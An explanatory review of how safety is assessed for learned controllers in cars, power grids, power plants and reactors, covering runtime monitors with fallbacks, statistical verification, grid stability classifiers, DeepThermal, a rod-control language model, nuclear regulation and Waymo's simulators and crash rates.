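A computer can check the model at every step of a run by comparing each observed change of state with the range the model allows. If a change falls outside that range, the computer switches control from the learned policy to a simpler one with its own safety proof. For the car whose brakes should reduce its speed by 2.75 to 3.25 m/s in half a second, a reduction of only 1.5 m/s would trigger the switch.

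A wider range causes fewer false alarms but misses more real errors, and errors just inside it can build up from step to step. If a car checks ten times a second and one normal observation in 20 falls outside the range, it will raise a false alarm about every two seconds. If only one in 10,000 does, false alarms come about every 17 minutes.

Fulton and Platzer introduced an early method of this type, justified speculative control, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). While the observations fit the model's equations, a learning program may choose only actions proved safe in KeYmaera X. When they do not fit, the proof no longer applies, and the program may choose any action. One variant then rewards the program for returning to states that the equations describe.

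Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car following another, from 12,848 starting states. With accurate equations and 100,000 training steps, the car never crashed, while ordinary reinforcement learning crashed from 10,492 starting states. But the car was very cautious and fell too far behind from 12,375 starting states. When the simulator randomly shortened the gap with a probability of 5 per cent, the trained policies crashed from three to seven starting states. At 50 per cent, they crashed from 41, or 34 with the variant. The method therefore provides a verified policy for normal conditions but no verified fallback.

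In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) later replaced the single model with a set of candidates. Their model-update learning allows only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and drops a candidate when an observation contradicts it. It can also favour safe actions that help distinguish the candidates. For example, if a car's brakes might slow it at either 3 or 6 m/s², the car would first leave enough room for the weaker braking, then follow more closely once a hard stop had ruled that out. In a test where an unknown constant changed the effect of the car's acceleration, the method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for justified speculative control.

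This guarantee requires that the true model is among the candidates and that at least one action is safe under all the remaining candidates. The true model must also stay the same. If the basic method rules out models with weak brakes while the car is on dry asphalt, it will not restore them when the road turns icy. In the test, the constant changed only between episodes, when the method started again with the full set of candidates.

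Fisac and colleagues had already tried a monitor with a safe fallback on a real quadrotor drone. They used reachability analysis to compute a region in which the quadrotor could avoid a collision despite any disturbance within estimated limits. Inside the region, a learning program controlled the quadrotor freely, and at the edge a safe action overrode it. A Gaussian process updated the limits during the flight. The quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path near the ground without crashing. When the researchers switched on a fan, a new disturbance for the quadrotor, the monitor detected the mismatch and the quadrotor retreated from the disturbed area. Without the monitor, it could hit the ground even under the safe policy. The task involved few state variables, and Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both of their main tools scale poorly.

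Jing and Nakahira's more recent certificate also works during operation, replacing any action that fails its test with the closest one that passes. Dejavu uses its fallback earlier, keeping the old policy in control until the new one has passed. It does not check afterwards whether the environment has changed, and Tangri and Calliess leave changing dynamics to future work.

### When no safe fallback exists

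A monitor can detect an error too late. In the earlier example of the car on snow, a monitor would detect the weak brakes only after the car had started braking. The car could then only keep braking, and it would still hit the obstacle. Jing and Nakahira give the example of a child who steps out from behind a bus too close to the car for it to stop. Their certificate always leaves at least one permitted action, because the best action is never worse than the average. But if the safety probability has already fallen to 10 per cent, a permitted action may do no more than keep it there.

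For some systems, switching off is not safe either. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat and needs cooling, and a quadrotor without power falls. A fallback that protects one machine can also endanger the whole system. The relays at Spanish power plants and the backup supplies of the Virginia data centres were in effect monitors with fallbacks. They protected the equipment behind them, but together they disturbed the grid.

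The fallback therefore has to work from wherever the system may be when the monitor reacts, and under the conditions that made the model fail. The car has to leave enough room to stop with weak brakes before any weakness is detected, or test its grip earlier. With monitoring, engineers may not have to assume the worst for the whole run, but they still need a limit on how much can go wrong before the monitor detects the change and the fallback takes effect.

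### Tests on hardware

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) compared, on real machines, evidence from a mathematical proof with evidence from a statistical test. They derived a linear controller with a proof that holds for simplified equations and a small region of starting states. They also trained neural-network policies in a simulator, gradually enlarging the region, and required each policy to pass the SMC-ES statistical test, again with a 1 per cent limit on failures. The final regions had 6 times the volume of the proven one for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times for a quadrotor.

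*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) also used hardware only for policies that had passed verification in simulation. The table combines results from both studies.

| Machine and policy | Evidence beforehand | Result on the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, linear controller | Proof on simplified equations | Needed at least 19 seconds to settle without a fan |
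| Cart and pole, final neural policy trained with noise | Statistical test in simulation | Settled in less than 2 seconds, with or without a fan |
| Cart and pole, early neural policy trained without noise | Statistical test on a smaller region | Failed to stabilise |
| Quadrotor, linear controller | Proof on simplified equations | Slow without a fan, failed with one |
| Quadrotor, final neural policies | Statistical test in simulation | Completed the course with and without a fan |
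| Cart and pole, standard deep reinforcement learning at 100 actions per second | Verification in simulation | Severely unstable |

The quadrotor results are a good argument against preferring a derived model merely because it allows a proof. The proof was correct, but the model's equations left out too much. The two failures on the cart are equally good evidence that a policy can pass verification in a simulator and still fail on the real machine. These simulators were built from physics, not learned, but a learned model can differ from the real system in the same way.

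Curcio, Cao and Caccamo suggest using the size of the verified region to judge whether a policy is ready for hardware. This is plausible, since a policy that works from more starting states and under more disturbances has more room for error. But their final policies had trained for longer and on harder scenarios, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the region's size. The hardware trials were also far too few to check a failure rate of 1 per cent.

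Trials on the real system should measure whether the policy stays within its safety limits as well as whether it completes the task. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a robot arm may place objects as accurately on hardware as in simulation but exceed its force limits.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test whether these guarantees hold on real machines. One team would certify 100 policies for small machines such as the cart and pole, each with 99 per cent confidence that it fails in at most 1 per cent of runs. A second team would run every policy 1,000 times on the real machine, under the conditions that the certificate specifies. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has less than a 1 in 200 chance of failing 20 times or more. If one or two policies failed that often, the certificates would be about as reliable as their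 stated confidence. If 20 did, the guarantees would not hold for real machines. At 20 seconds per run, the experiment would take about 23 days of running time on one machine.

The second team should then repeat the runs with a modified policy, a hidden condition and a changed environment, and record whether a monitor reacts in time for the fallback to work. Policies with proofs on derived models should go through the same trials.

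Success would be strong evidence for failure rates of about 1 per cent on small machines. Testing a rate of one in a million would take 3 million runs, or nearly two years on the cart. Nobody can run a national grid or a reactor close to failure that often, so engineers will still have to justify each assumption for those systems.

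## Learned models and learned controllers in power grids and power plants

Machine learning has two different uses in power grids and power plants. A learned model can assess decisions that somebody else makes, for example by predicting whether the grid would survive the loss of a line under the operators' plan for the next hour. Operators may act on its wrong predictions, but the model does not switch or adjust anything itself. A learned policy chooses the actions, such as which line to disconnect or how far to open a valve, so engineers have to assess the policy together with the grid or plant it controls. *Data-driven methods for real-time dynamic stability assessment and control*, a thesis from Chalmers University in Sweden, develops both for grids, with separate methods for normal operation and for emergencies.

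### Why operators cannot simulate every contingency

The N-1 check computes the voltages and currents at which a grid settles after it loses an element. Dynamic security assessment also simulates the seconds before it settles. A short circuit prevents nearby generators from delivering their power while their turbines keep driving them, so their rotors speed up and move ahead of the others. If they get too far ahead, they fall out of step with the grid and have to disconnect. Engineers often summarise such a simulation in one number:

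η = (360° − Δ) / (360° + Δ)

Δ is the largest angle reached between any two generators' rotors. The grid counts as stable if η is positive, which means Δ stays below 360 degrees.

*Steady-state data-driven dynamic stability assessment in the Korean power system* (Song, Min and Jung, 2025) reports that one such simulation takes 3.9 seconds on a model of South Korea's whole grid. The Korean control system looks up to six hours ahead and has 15 minutes to assess eight cases. If it spent all that time running simulations one after another, it could check 28 contingencies per case. But Korea's rules require the grid to withstand the loss of any two lines at once. A grid with 1,000 lines has almost 500,000 pairs, and simulating them one after another would take more than 22 days for a single case. Finishing one case in 15 minutes would take about 2,200 processors, and finishing all eight would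 take eight times as many.

More detailed simulations take longer. A tool presented at ESIG, an association of grid engineers, simulates the voltage waveform, which matters for inverters, and starts a new round of simulations every 30 to 60 minutes. According to *Explainable machine learning for real time frequency stability assessment* (2026), operators often have to use a subset of scenarios or a simplified model. They may then run the grid less economically than possible or, at worst, miss an approaching blackout.

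### From decision trees to pretrained networks

With a classifier, engineers can run the slow simulations in advance. They simulate a contingency from many grid states, label each state secure or insecure, and fit the classifier to predict the label from conditions before the fault. During operation, the classifier only has to evaluate a formula.

Researchers were trying pattern recognition for this purpose in the 1970s. From the 1980s, Louis Wehenkel and colleagues in Liège trained decision trees, which apply a series of tests, such as whether the flow on a certain line exceeds a limit. An engineer can read a small tree and compare it with experience. Researchers later used support vector machines, which draw a boundary between secure and insecure states, and neural networks. Some neural networks use measurements taken during or just after a fault to trigger automatic emergency controls,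 so an operator has no time to check their outputs.

Song and colleagues chose a simple classifier, a support vector machine whose two inputs are the power flowing from the coastal power stations to the capital region and the difference in voltage angle between the two areas. These inputs largely reflect how far ahead the coastal generators' rotors already are when a fault occurs. The researchers labeled their data by running 207,360 simulations of a short circuit on the 765-kilovolt network. The classifier produces a result in 0.0043 seconds, about 900 times as fast as a simulation.

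On average, its answers agreed with the simulations in 93.5 per cent of test cases. Accuracy was highest in September, at 97 per cent, and lowest in December, at 87.5 per cent, when the control system recorded a lot of faulty data. These figures are less impressive given that about eight in nine of the simulated cases were stable. A program that always answered "stable" would be right 89 per cent of the time but miss every dangerous case.

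The researchers also had to train a separate classifier for every month, because demand and the generators in service change with the seasons. When they merged three months of data, accuracy fell from 92 to 85 per cent. A classifier this dependent on the season could also fail when an unplanned outage changes the grid mid-month.

### A study on a 68-bus grid

*Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, 2026) uses TabPFN to try to reduce the number of simulations and cover many contingencies with one model. TabPFN is a neural network that other researchers had trained on 100 million artificial tables. The user supplies a table of solved examples, and TabPFN predicts the labels of new rows without further training, much as a chatbot can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt.

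The test grid has 68 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads connect. Arowolo and colleagues considered 22 contingencies, in each of which a short circuit occurs at a bus and the protection clears it after 0.1 seconds by disconnecting a line. They simulated every contingency from 120,000 grid states, with loads up to 50 per cent above or below normal. Each state consists of the active power, reactive power, voltage and angle at every bus, 272 numbers in all. The simulations took about 147 processor-hours in total.

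In the main test, one model was trained on 1,200 solved examples of each contingency, or 26,400 in all, and classified 12,000 new states per contingency. A second test covered contingencies for which the model had only ten examples. For these, the fault's location was described by its electrical distance from eight reference buses, so that the model could draw on examples of similar faults. The table gives averages over the contingencies. The false-alarm rates were calculated from the reported accuracies.

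| Test | Insecure states missed | Secure states wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known contingencies, TabPFN | 9.9% | 3.1% |
| Known contingencies, an older method that also covers all of them at once | 24.3% | 8.8% |
| New contingency with ten examples, TabPFN | 16.4% | 9.0% |
| New contingency at a new location with ten examples, TabPFN | 21.8% | 18.2% |

Results were much worse than average for the contingency in which only 1 per cent of states were insecure. TabPFN missed 41 per cent of these insecure states, and the older method missed 97 per cent. The model's 1,200 examples included only about 12 insecure states. On a well-run grid, insecure states are rare for most contingencies, so this result may be more relevant to operators than the averages.

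Training on more simulations improves accuracy. With 12,000 examples and a separate model for each contingency, the best neural network in the comparison missed 2.1 per cent of insecure states and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of secure ones. But engineers would have to train hundreds or thousands of such models for a large grid and update them whenever the grid changed.

The study covers one grid, one type of fault and one clearing time. TabPFN also accepts at most 2,000 inputs, enough for 500 buses at four inputs each, but national grids have thousands of buses. Arowolo and colleagues plan to compress the inputs and try the method on the French grid. They advise operators to validate the model's output before making a decision.

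### Why a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

Suppose one in 1,000 combinations of grid state and contingency is insecure, and a classifier misses 10 per cent of the insecure ones and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the secure ones. Out of 100,000 combinations, it flags 90 of the 100 insecure ones and 2,997 secure ones, so 97 per cent of its alarms are false. Operators who acted on every alarm would usually be paying power stations to change their output unnecessarily, and would probably soon start ignoring the alarms.

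However, operators can simulate the flagged cases before they act. At 3.9 seconds each, this takes 3.3 hours of computing, compared with 108 hours for all 100,000. The ten missed cases are more serious. Operators do not simulate cases classified as secure, so in these ten they run the grid in a state from which a single fault could cause a blackout.

Engineers can accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. If a classifier estimates the probability p that a case is insecure, it should raise an alarm when

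p > F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much, the classifier should flag every case with a probability above about 0.01 per cent. This works only if the estimates are accurate at such low probabilities, which is hard to achieve with a dozen insecure examples.

The physics-based assessment that Albustami and Taha built after the Iberian blackout is more cautious. In 2,782 combinations of an event and a power plant, it missed no disconnections but raised 264 false alarms. When they allowed for voltage measurement errors of 0.2 per cent, false alarms rose to 362, still with no misses. The assessment predicts which plants will disconnect, whereas TabPFN predicts whether generators stay in step, so their results are not directly comparable. But false alarms are preferable to misses when an assessment is used to choose which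 cases engineers examine more closely.

### AI in control rooms

Italy's grid operator, Terna, has developed a learned classifier that classifies the state of the Italian grid in real time. *Practical implementation and Operational Experience of Machine Learning Surrogate Model* (Giannuzzi, 2026) describes the classifier, which combines boosted decision trees with a neural network and has three applications in Terna's national control room. It avoids the massive simulations that such assessments currently rely on.

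Other tools help operators handle information. EPRI (2026) offers an assistant called aLLarMa, which answers questions in plain English about alarms and the network, and ranks alarms by urgency. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes how the software company discussed its experience with such systems at a 2026 conference in Montreal, alongside California's grid operator, EPRI and a US national laboratory. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools that support grid operators in real time.

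In North America, NERC-certified human operators make the decisions in a control room. They are a good safeguard against false alarms, since they can look into an alarm before acting, but a much weaker one against problems that raise no alarm, because they then have no particular reason to look. They are also a weak safeguard when an assistant ranks an important alarm too far down its list.

A model that advises operators can also become part of a control policy. Korea's operators prepare automatic responses to severe faults, such as disconnecting a generator, and Song and colleagues suggest that their classifier could replace the complicated rules for these responses. A false alarm could then disconnect a power station that the grid needs.

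NERC's alert and draft standards on data centres concern the electricity that AI consumes. Grid companies that use AI in control rooms mostly have to apply rules written for other software. One of NERC's security standards, CIP-010, requires them to record the configuration of important computers and authorise changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier can change how a tool behaves by updating its AI model, without altering anything in that record. The consultancy has an interest in selling advice on such problems, but this gap would matter for any safety assessment.

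The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has published guidance on AI in the computers that control physical equipment. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) explains its four principles, beginning with understanding AI and considering where to use it. The guidance does not set a maximum error rate for a security classifier. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited how its utilities use AI and sees a risk in their growing dependence on it.

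### Policies that switch lines and regulate voltage

Switching the connections at a substation can relieve an overloaded line at little cost, because it changes the path the power takes. But a substation with two busbars and ten connections has 512 distinct arrangements, and four such substations have almost 70 billion combinations. Simulating them all is impossible, which makes a learned policy attractive.

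The French grid operator RTE has run competitions on this problem since 2019, under the name Learning to Run a Power Network. A program controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps, for days or weeks at a time. It may switch lines, rearrange substations and change generator output. Lines that stay overloaded disconnect automatically, and the run ends if customers lose power. Many successful entries did nothing until a line came close to its limit, then used a simulator to compare a short list of actions that a neural network had proposed.

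The competition score combines operating costs with a large penalty for a blackout, so it measures safety only as part of an average. The share of runs without a blackout would be a better measure, but small test sets give little information about rare failures. If a policy has no blackouts in 24 independent test weeks, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it would cause a blackout in fewer than one week in eight.

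Wang, Xu and colleagues published a voltage-control benchmark in 2021 in which learned policies adjust the reactive power of solar inverters on local networks with 33, 141 and 322 buses. Its main safety measure is the share of time steps in which every voltage stays within 5 per cent of its nominal value. Under a policy that scores 99 per cent, voltages may still be outside that range for 14 minutes a day. The score also doesn't distinguish a voltage 6 per cent above nominal from one 20 per cent above, although only the second is likely to destroy equipment.

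Some learned devices would have to switch lines within a fraction of a second. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) compares four learned detectors that decide whether a line has a fault and should disconnect. Before a fault, they gave false trips in at most 0.025 per cent of cases on average. Just after a fault had been cleared, the rate was between 0.12 and 0.16 per cent. An overall average would hide this difference, which matters because a false trip does more harm when the grid has just lost another element. Very low limits on false trips are also hard to check. If the limit is one in 100,000 cases, the roughly 320,000 cases used to set the detectors contain at most three, too few for a precise estimate.

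In 2021, researchers showed on voltage and switching tasks that manipulated inputs can mislead standard learned policies. Later research has tried to protect the measurements. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) presents a neural network that estimates the voltages on a 118-bus grid from readings that an attacker may have falsified. It learns from the laws of physics instead of examples of attacks. In the simulated attacks, the false readings in each zone add up to within about 0.1 per cent of the true total, so an operator who checked only the totals would probably not notice them. A better estimator would give a learned policy more reliable inputs, but engineers would still have to show that the policy is safe with the remaining errors.

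### DeepThermal

Coal-fired power stations have tried a learned policy on real equipment. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy that recommends settings for the coal mills, for the air that enters the furnace at 20 to 48 places, and for the steam circuit. They could not let a learning program experiment on a boiler, so they used one to two years of each plant's records, taken every 20 to 30 seconds, for a total of 1 to 2 million. They condensed more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls into 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions.

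From these they trained a simulator, a neural network whose structure follows the plant. It first predicts how the coal mills will behave, then uses the result to predict the combustion, and finally the steam. The policy learned from a mixture of real records and simulated steps. To keep the policy from exploiting the simulator's mistakes, Zhan and colleagues checked each simulated step:

1. They added small random changes to the simulator's input several times. If its predictions varied too much, they discarded the step.
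2. They estimated how common similar situations were in the plant's records. If the estimate p was below a threshold l, they reduced the reward r for the step to r / (1 + κ(l − p)), where κ sets the strength of the penalty.

If κ(l − p) is 1, for example, the step earns half its normal reward. These checks keep the policy close to familiar conditions, but they do not bound the simulator's error, because a simulator can be insensitive to small changes in its input and still be wrong. The simulator's published root-mean-square error is also smaller than its mean absolute error, which is impossible if both describe the same predictions.

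The reward weights combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower emissions of nitrogen oxides at 0.2. Breaches of the limits on load, pressure and temperature count as costs. Training keeps the expected sum of these costs below a threshold, so it limits breaches only on average.

Zhan and colleagues deployed the system at four power stations in China. In tests lasting 1 to 1.5 hours, human operators adjusted the plant as the policy recommended. At the Nanning station, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points at three levels of output, within about an hour. Raising efficiency by half a percentage point at a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

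The tests are much weaker evidence of safety. Zhan and colleagues report safe operation at all four stations, but three tests of 1.5 hours total only 4.5 hours. If no limit was breached in that time, engineers could say with 95 per cent confidence only that breaches occur less often than once every 90 minutes. The operators could also have refused a dangerous recommendation, so the tests do not show how safe the policy would be on its own.

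The records may be misleading if operators reacted to signs that no sensor recorded. Zhan and colleagues note that sensors miss part of what happens in the hottest areas of the boiler. The system is also designed to be retrained every few months as the equipment ages, and each new version would need its own assessment.

### A language model for reactor control

*Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, December 2025) tests a small language model, with 360 million parameters, that moves the control rods of a simulated reactor. The model reads the present and desired power as text and writes six numbers, which give the position, timing and speed of two groups of control rods. KOMODO, a physics-based reactor simulator, then carries out the command.

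The researchers trained versions of the model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated scenarios and tested each version in 2,000 new runs. The table shows how often the final power was close enough to the target.

| Training scenarios | Within 1% | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

More training data reduced errors, especially large ones. The mean error fell from 10.05 per cent with the smallest training set to 0.61 per cent with the largest. The best version still missed the target by more than 5 per cent in 53 of its 2,000 runs. The paper also gives a worst-case error of less than 2 per cent, which contradicts that count.

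All the failures at the 5 per cent limit occurred when the requested change in power was below 10 per cent. For changes that small, even a command that did not move the rods would nearly always end within 10 per cent of the target. The perfect score in the last column is therefore partly due to the generous limit, although the model also met the 5 per cent limit in every run with a larger change.

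The test leaves out most of what a safety assessment would need. It checks only the power at the end of a run, so a run could pass even if the power had risen dangerously before then. The model issues a single command and cannot correct it, because it receives no information about the reactor's state until the run is over. Every run starts with the control rods in the same positions and the cooling system in its normal state. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not cover abnormal conditions or faulty sensors, and they propose the model as one component among other safeguards.

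Lee and colleagues also compared the model with simpler controllers. A formula with one fixed setting met the 5 per cent limit in 40.7 per cent of runs, and a version with six settings for different changes in power met it in 75.8 per cent. They say that neither formula represents the best conventional control, so the comparison does not show that a reactor needs a language model.

Bye (2026) writes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. With no errors above 10 per cent in 2,000 runs, there is 95 per cent confidence that such errors occur in less than 0.15 per cent of runs. This limit is about 1,500 times the failure rate Bye gives.

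### What nuclear regulators accept

Regulators have so far mostly studied how their existing rules apply to AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides in October 2024. It found them generally sufficient to accommodate AI, with some areas that may need clarification. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists eight categories of potential gaps, which affect 71 of the guides:

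- manual actions that a guide implies
- special computations
- testing before and during start-up that may leave out AI
- conditions in the control room under autonomous operation
- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting
- software for critical applications
- support for radiation safety
- miscellaneous matters, including training and the design of equipment for human users

The consultants' review recommends guidance on data quality, systematic tests that cover rare events, fail-safe design, and checking computations and predictions. Guidance on rare events would be particularly useful, since both DeepThermal and the rod-control model lack evidence about them.

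An NRC working group then considered nine ways to proceed. It preferred issuing guidance, from a desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options included writing new rules, doing nothing, and relying on professional societies' AI standards. Dennis observes that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete.

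The NRC has since published a strategic plan for AI (September 2025) and held a public workshop (September 2026). NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US government's new name for AI, lists both, and a steering committee, among the agency's achievements. None of the three sets a standard of proof for a learned controller.

In September 2024, the US, Canadian and British nuclear regulators jointly published principles for developing AI systems in nuclear applications. The regulators encourage beneficial uses and call for action on the challenges of a fast-changing technology. The US regulator, the NRC, is now working with French and German partners to put principles into practice, but that project is about analysing text such as event reports, not controlling reactors.

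*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an international exercise that came closer to a real safety case. Regulators, plant operators and technology specialists examined a mock case for an AI system that detects anomalies in a nuclear plant's live data. They saw considerable value in such monitoring but found it still hard to justify technically. They suggested strict limits to keep the system from operating outside the conditions in its training data, and independent checks of those data. For uses with serious consequences, they concluded that explaining the AI's output is not enough and wanted several independent safeguards, such as a physics model or fixed rules that confirm the output. They also recommended that the industry set up a group to write technical guidance.

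Bye, of the Norwegian research institute IFE, argues that a learned controller could be acceptable if engineers confine it to a few inputs and outputs, test it for exactly that use, and provide a back-up safety system. The safety claim would then depend mainly on the back-up system. He considers the emergency shutdown system not ready for AI. He is stricter still about language models because they can produce false answers, and he considers a model that is right 94 per cent of the time useless for this purpose.

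A back-up can make dangerous failures much rarer. If a controller fails dangerously in one manoeuvre out of 1,000, and an independent shutdown system fails to respond in one case out of 1,000, both fail together in one manoeuvre out of a million. Engineers can test each of these rates with a few thousand runs, instead of the 3 million needed to test the combined rate directly. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If both systems rely on the same faulty sensor, they may fail together every time. Operators can also override a back-up, as they did at Three Mile Island.

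## Learned simulators and road evidence for autonomous vehicles

Self-driving taxis offer much better evidence about learned policies than grids or power plants do, because thousands of them already drive on public streets without a human driver. Their developers test new software in simulators learned from data, and researchers can then compare the taxis' crashes on the road with those of human drivers.

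### From replayed recordings to generated worlds

A driving simulator has to run in a closed loop, meaning that at each step it supplies the sensor data the car would record after the software's last action. The simplest kind replays a recorded drive, so other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. Suppose a robotaxi once braked at 2 m/s² while another car stayed 10 metres behind it. New software brakes at 4 m/s² there, so t seconds after braking starts, the robotaxi is t² metres behind its recorded position. The replayed car hits it after 3.2 seconds, although a real driver would have braked harder too.

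Engineers can avoid such false collisions with a learned traffic model, in which other road users react to the tested car. If the tested car leaves the recorded route, the simulator also needs new camera images, showing the street from the car's new positions. One common method rebuilds the recorded scene from millions of small coloured blobs, called Gaussian splats, and draws it from each new position. This works poorly when the new route is too far from the recorded one, because the original cameras never recorded parts of the scene.

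A generative model can fill in those parts. It draws the next sensor data at random from a learned distribution:

o(t+1) ~ p( o | o(0), …, o(t), a(0), …, a(t), c )

Here o is the sensor data, a is the car's action and c stands for conditions engineers choose, such as rain. The model learns from many other streets what is usually behind a parked van and generates something similar, so the result is a guess about what was there, even if it looks entirely convincing.

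### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, introduced such a simulator in February 2026. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments and was trained on a very large collection of videos. The videos cover a far wider range of events than Waymo's own drives, and a simulator trained only on those drives would have little basis for simulating events the cars had never encountered. Waymo then trained the model further to produce both camera images and lidar data, which are distances measured with laser pulses.

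Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

| Control | What engineers can change | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Driving actions | The tested car's own route | Check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding |
| Scene layout | Roads, traffic lights, position and behaviour of other road users | Put an extra vehicle in the car's path |
| Language | Time of day, weather, or the whole scene | Cover a tropical street in snow |

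They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with both camera and lidar data. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because it starts from real footage. Another published example begins with a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle, then switches to generated images while the Waymo car evades it.

Waymo's other examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The videos show that the model can produce such scenes, but Waymo published no accuracy measurements alongside them. It did not report how far the generated lidar distances are from measured ones, or whether its software drives the same way in a generated scene as in the real one. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Waymo says its internal benchmarks show the highest level of realism to date.

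A realistic image is also not enough for a safety test, because it can show water convincingly without establishing how deep the water is or at what speed the car would lose its grip. Waymo acknowledges that stable quality is harder to maintain as a simulation gets longer, and has developed a more efficient version of the model for long scenes.

### Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes three systems built on one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver chooses the car's path, the Simulator generates situations for the Driver, and the Critic identifies poor driving. Waymo trains a large "teacher" version of each system, then uses it to train a smaller "student" that can run in a car or simulate hundreds of millions of miles. A safety assessment has to cover the student Driver because that version runs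 in the car.

The Driver learns in two loops. In the inner loop, it practises in the Simulator by reinforcement learning. The outer loop starts on real roads:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in the records of driverless trips.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them.
3. The new Driver repeats such situations in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem is gone.
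4. Waymo releases the new version once its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

This way, the whole fleet can learn from one car's mistake. But all three systems come from the same model, so they may share its weaknesses. The Critic might then miss the Driver's mistakes, just as a reactor's controller and its back-up may fail together if they rely on the same faulty sensor.

As a further safeguard, a separate program in the car checks each path the Waymo Driver proposes. It resembles the monitors that other researchers use to override a learned policy. In its account, Waymo does not state how often this program stops a dangerous path or lets one through.

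### The dispute over rare events

The developers mainly argue that a car should encounter rare dangers in simulation before it encounters them on the road. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would have occurred about twice in that distance, far too few times to learn from. In a simulator, engineers can create thousands of versions of such an event without anyone getting hurt when the software fails.

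Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous-vehicle safety, argues that even the best simulator cannot anticipate every hazard. He also sees poorly understood risks in designing robotaxis with synthetic data. "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" he asked Axios. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, expects deaths if companies use simulated data both to build and to validate these models. She thinks companies do too little testing to know whether the models are good enough.

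Engineers should still test the hazards they can simulate, even though, as Koopman says, the list of hazards will never be complete. Waymo also writes that no amount of simulation can replicate what its cars encounter when they drive on their own. Koopman and Waymo therefore both expect robotaxis to meet some hazards for the first time on public roads. They disagree about whether robotaxis are tested enough before then, and Waymo cites its crash record as evidence that they are.

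### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. They compared those miles with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

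Counting crashes fairly was difficult because, for most of this period, self-driving companies had to report even trivial contact, while more than half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. The three researchers therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 159 such crashes, including doubtful cases, among the 736 involving self-driving vehicles from all companies. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of the 159, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

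| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With non-fatal injuries | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall result, 68 per cent fewer crashes, is far too large to be due to chance. For cyclists, three crashes are too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers. The reduction varied between cities, from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but that rate is based on only two crashes.

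The researchers judged the descriptions subjectively, but the records support their judgements. The records mention police involvement in 68 per cent of the crashes that the researchers clearly considered reportable, and in only 16 per cent of those they did not. The injury figure needs more caution, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. These cars had nobody inside to injure, so some of the reduction is unrelated to how well they drive. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars still drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger.

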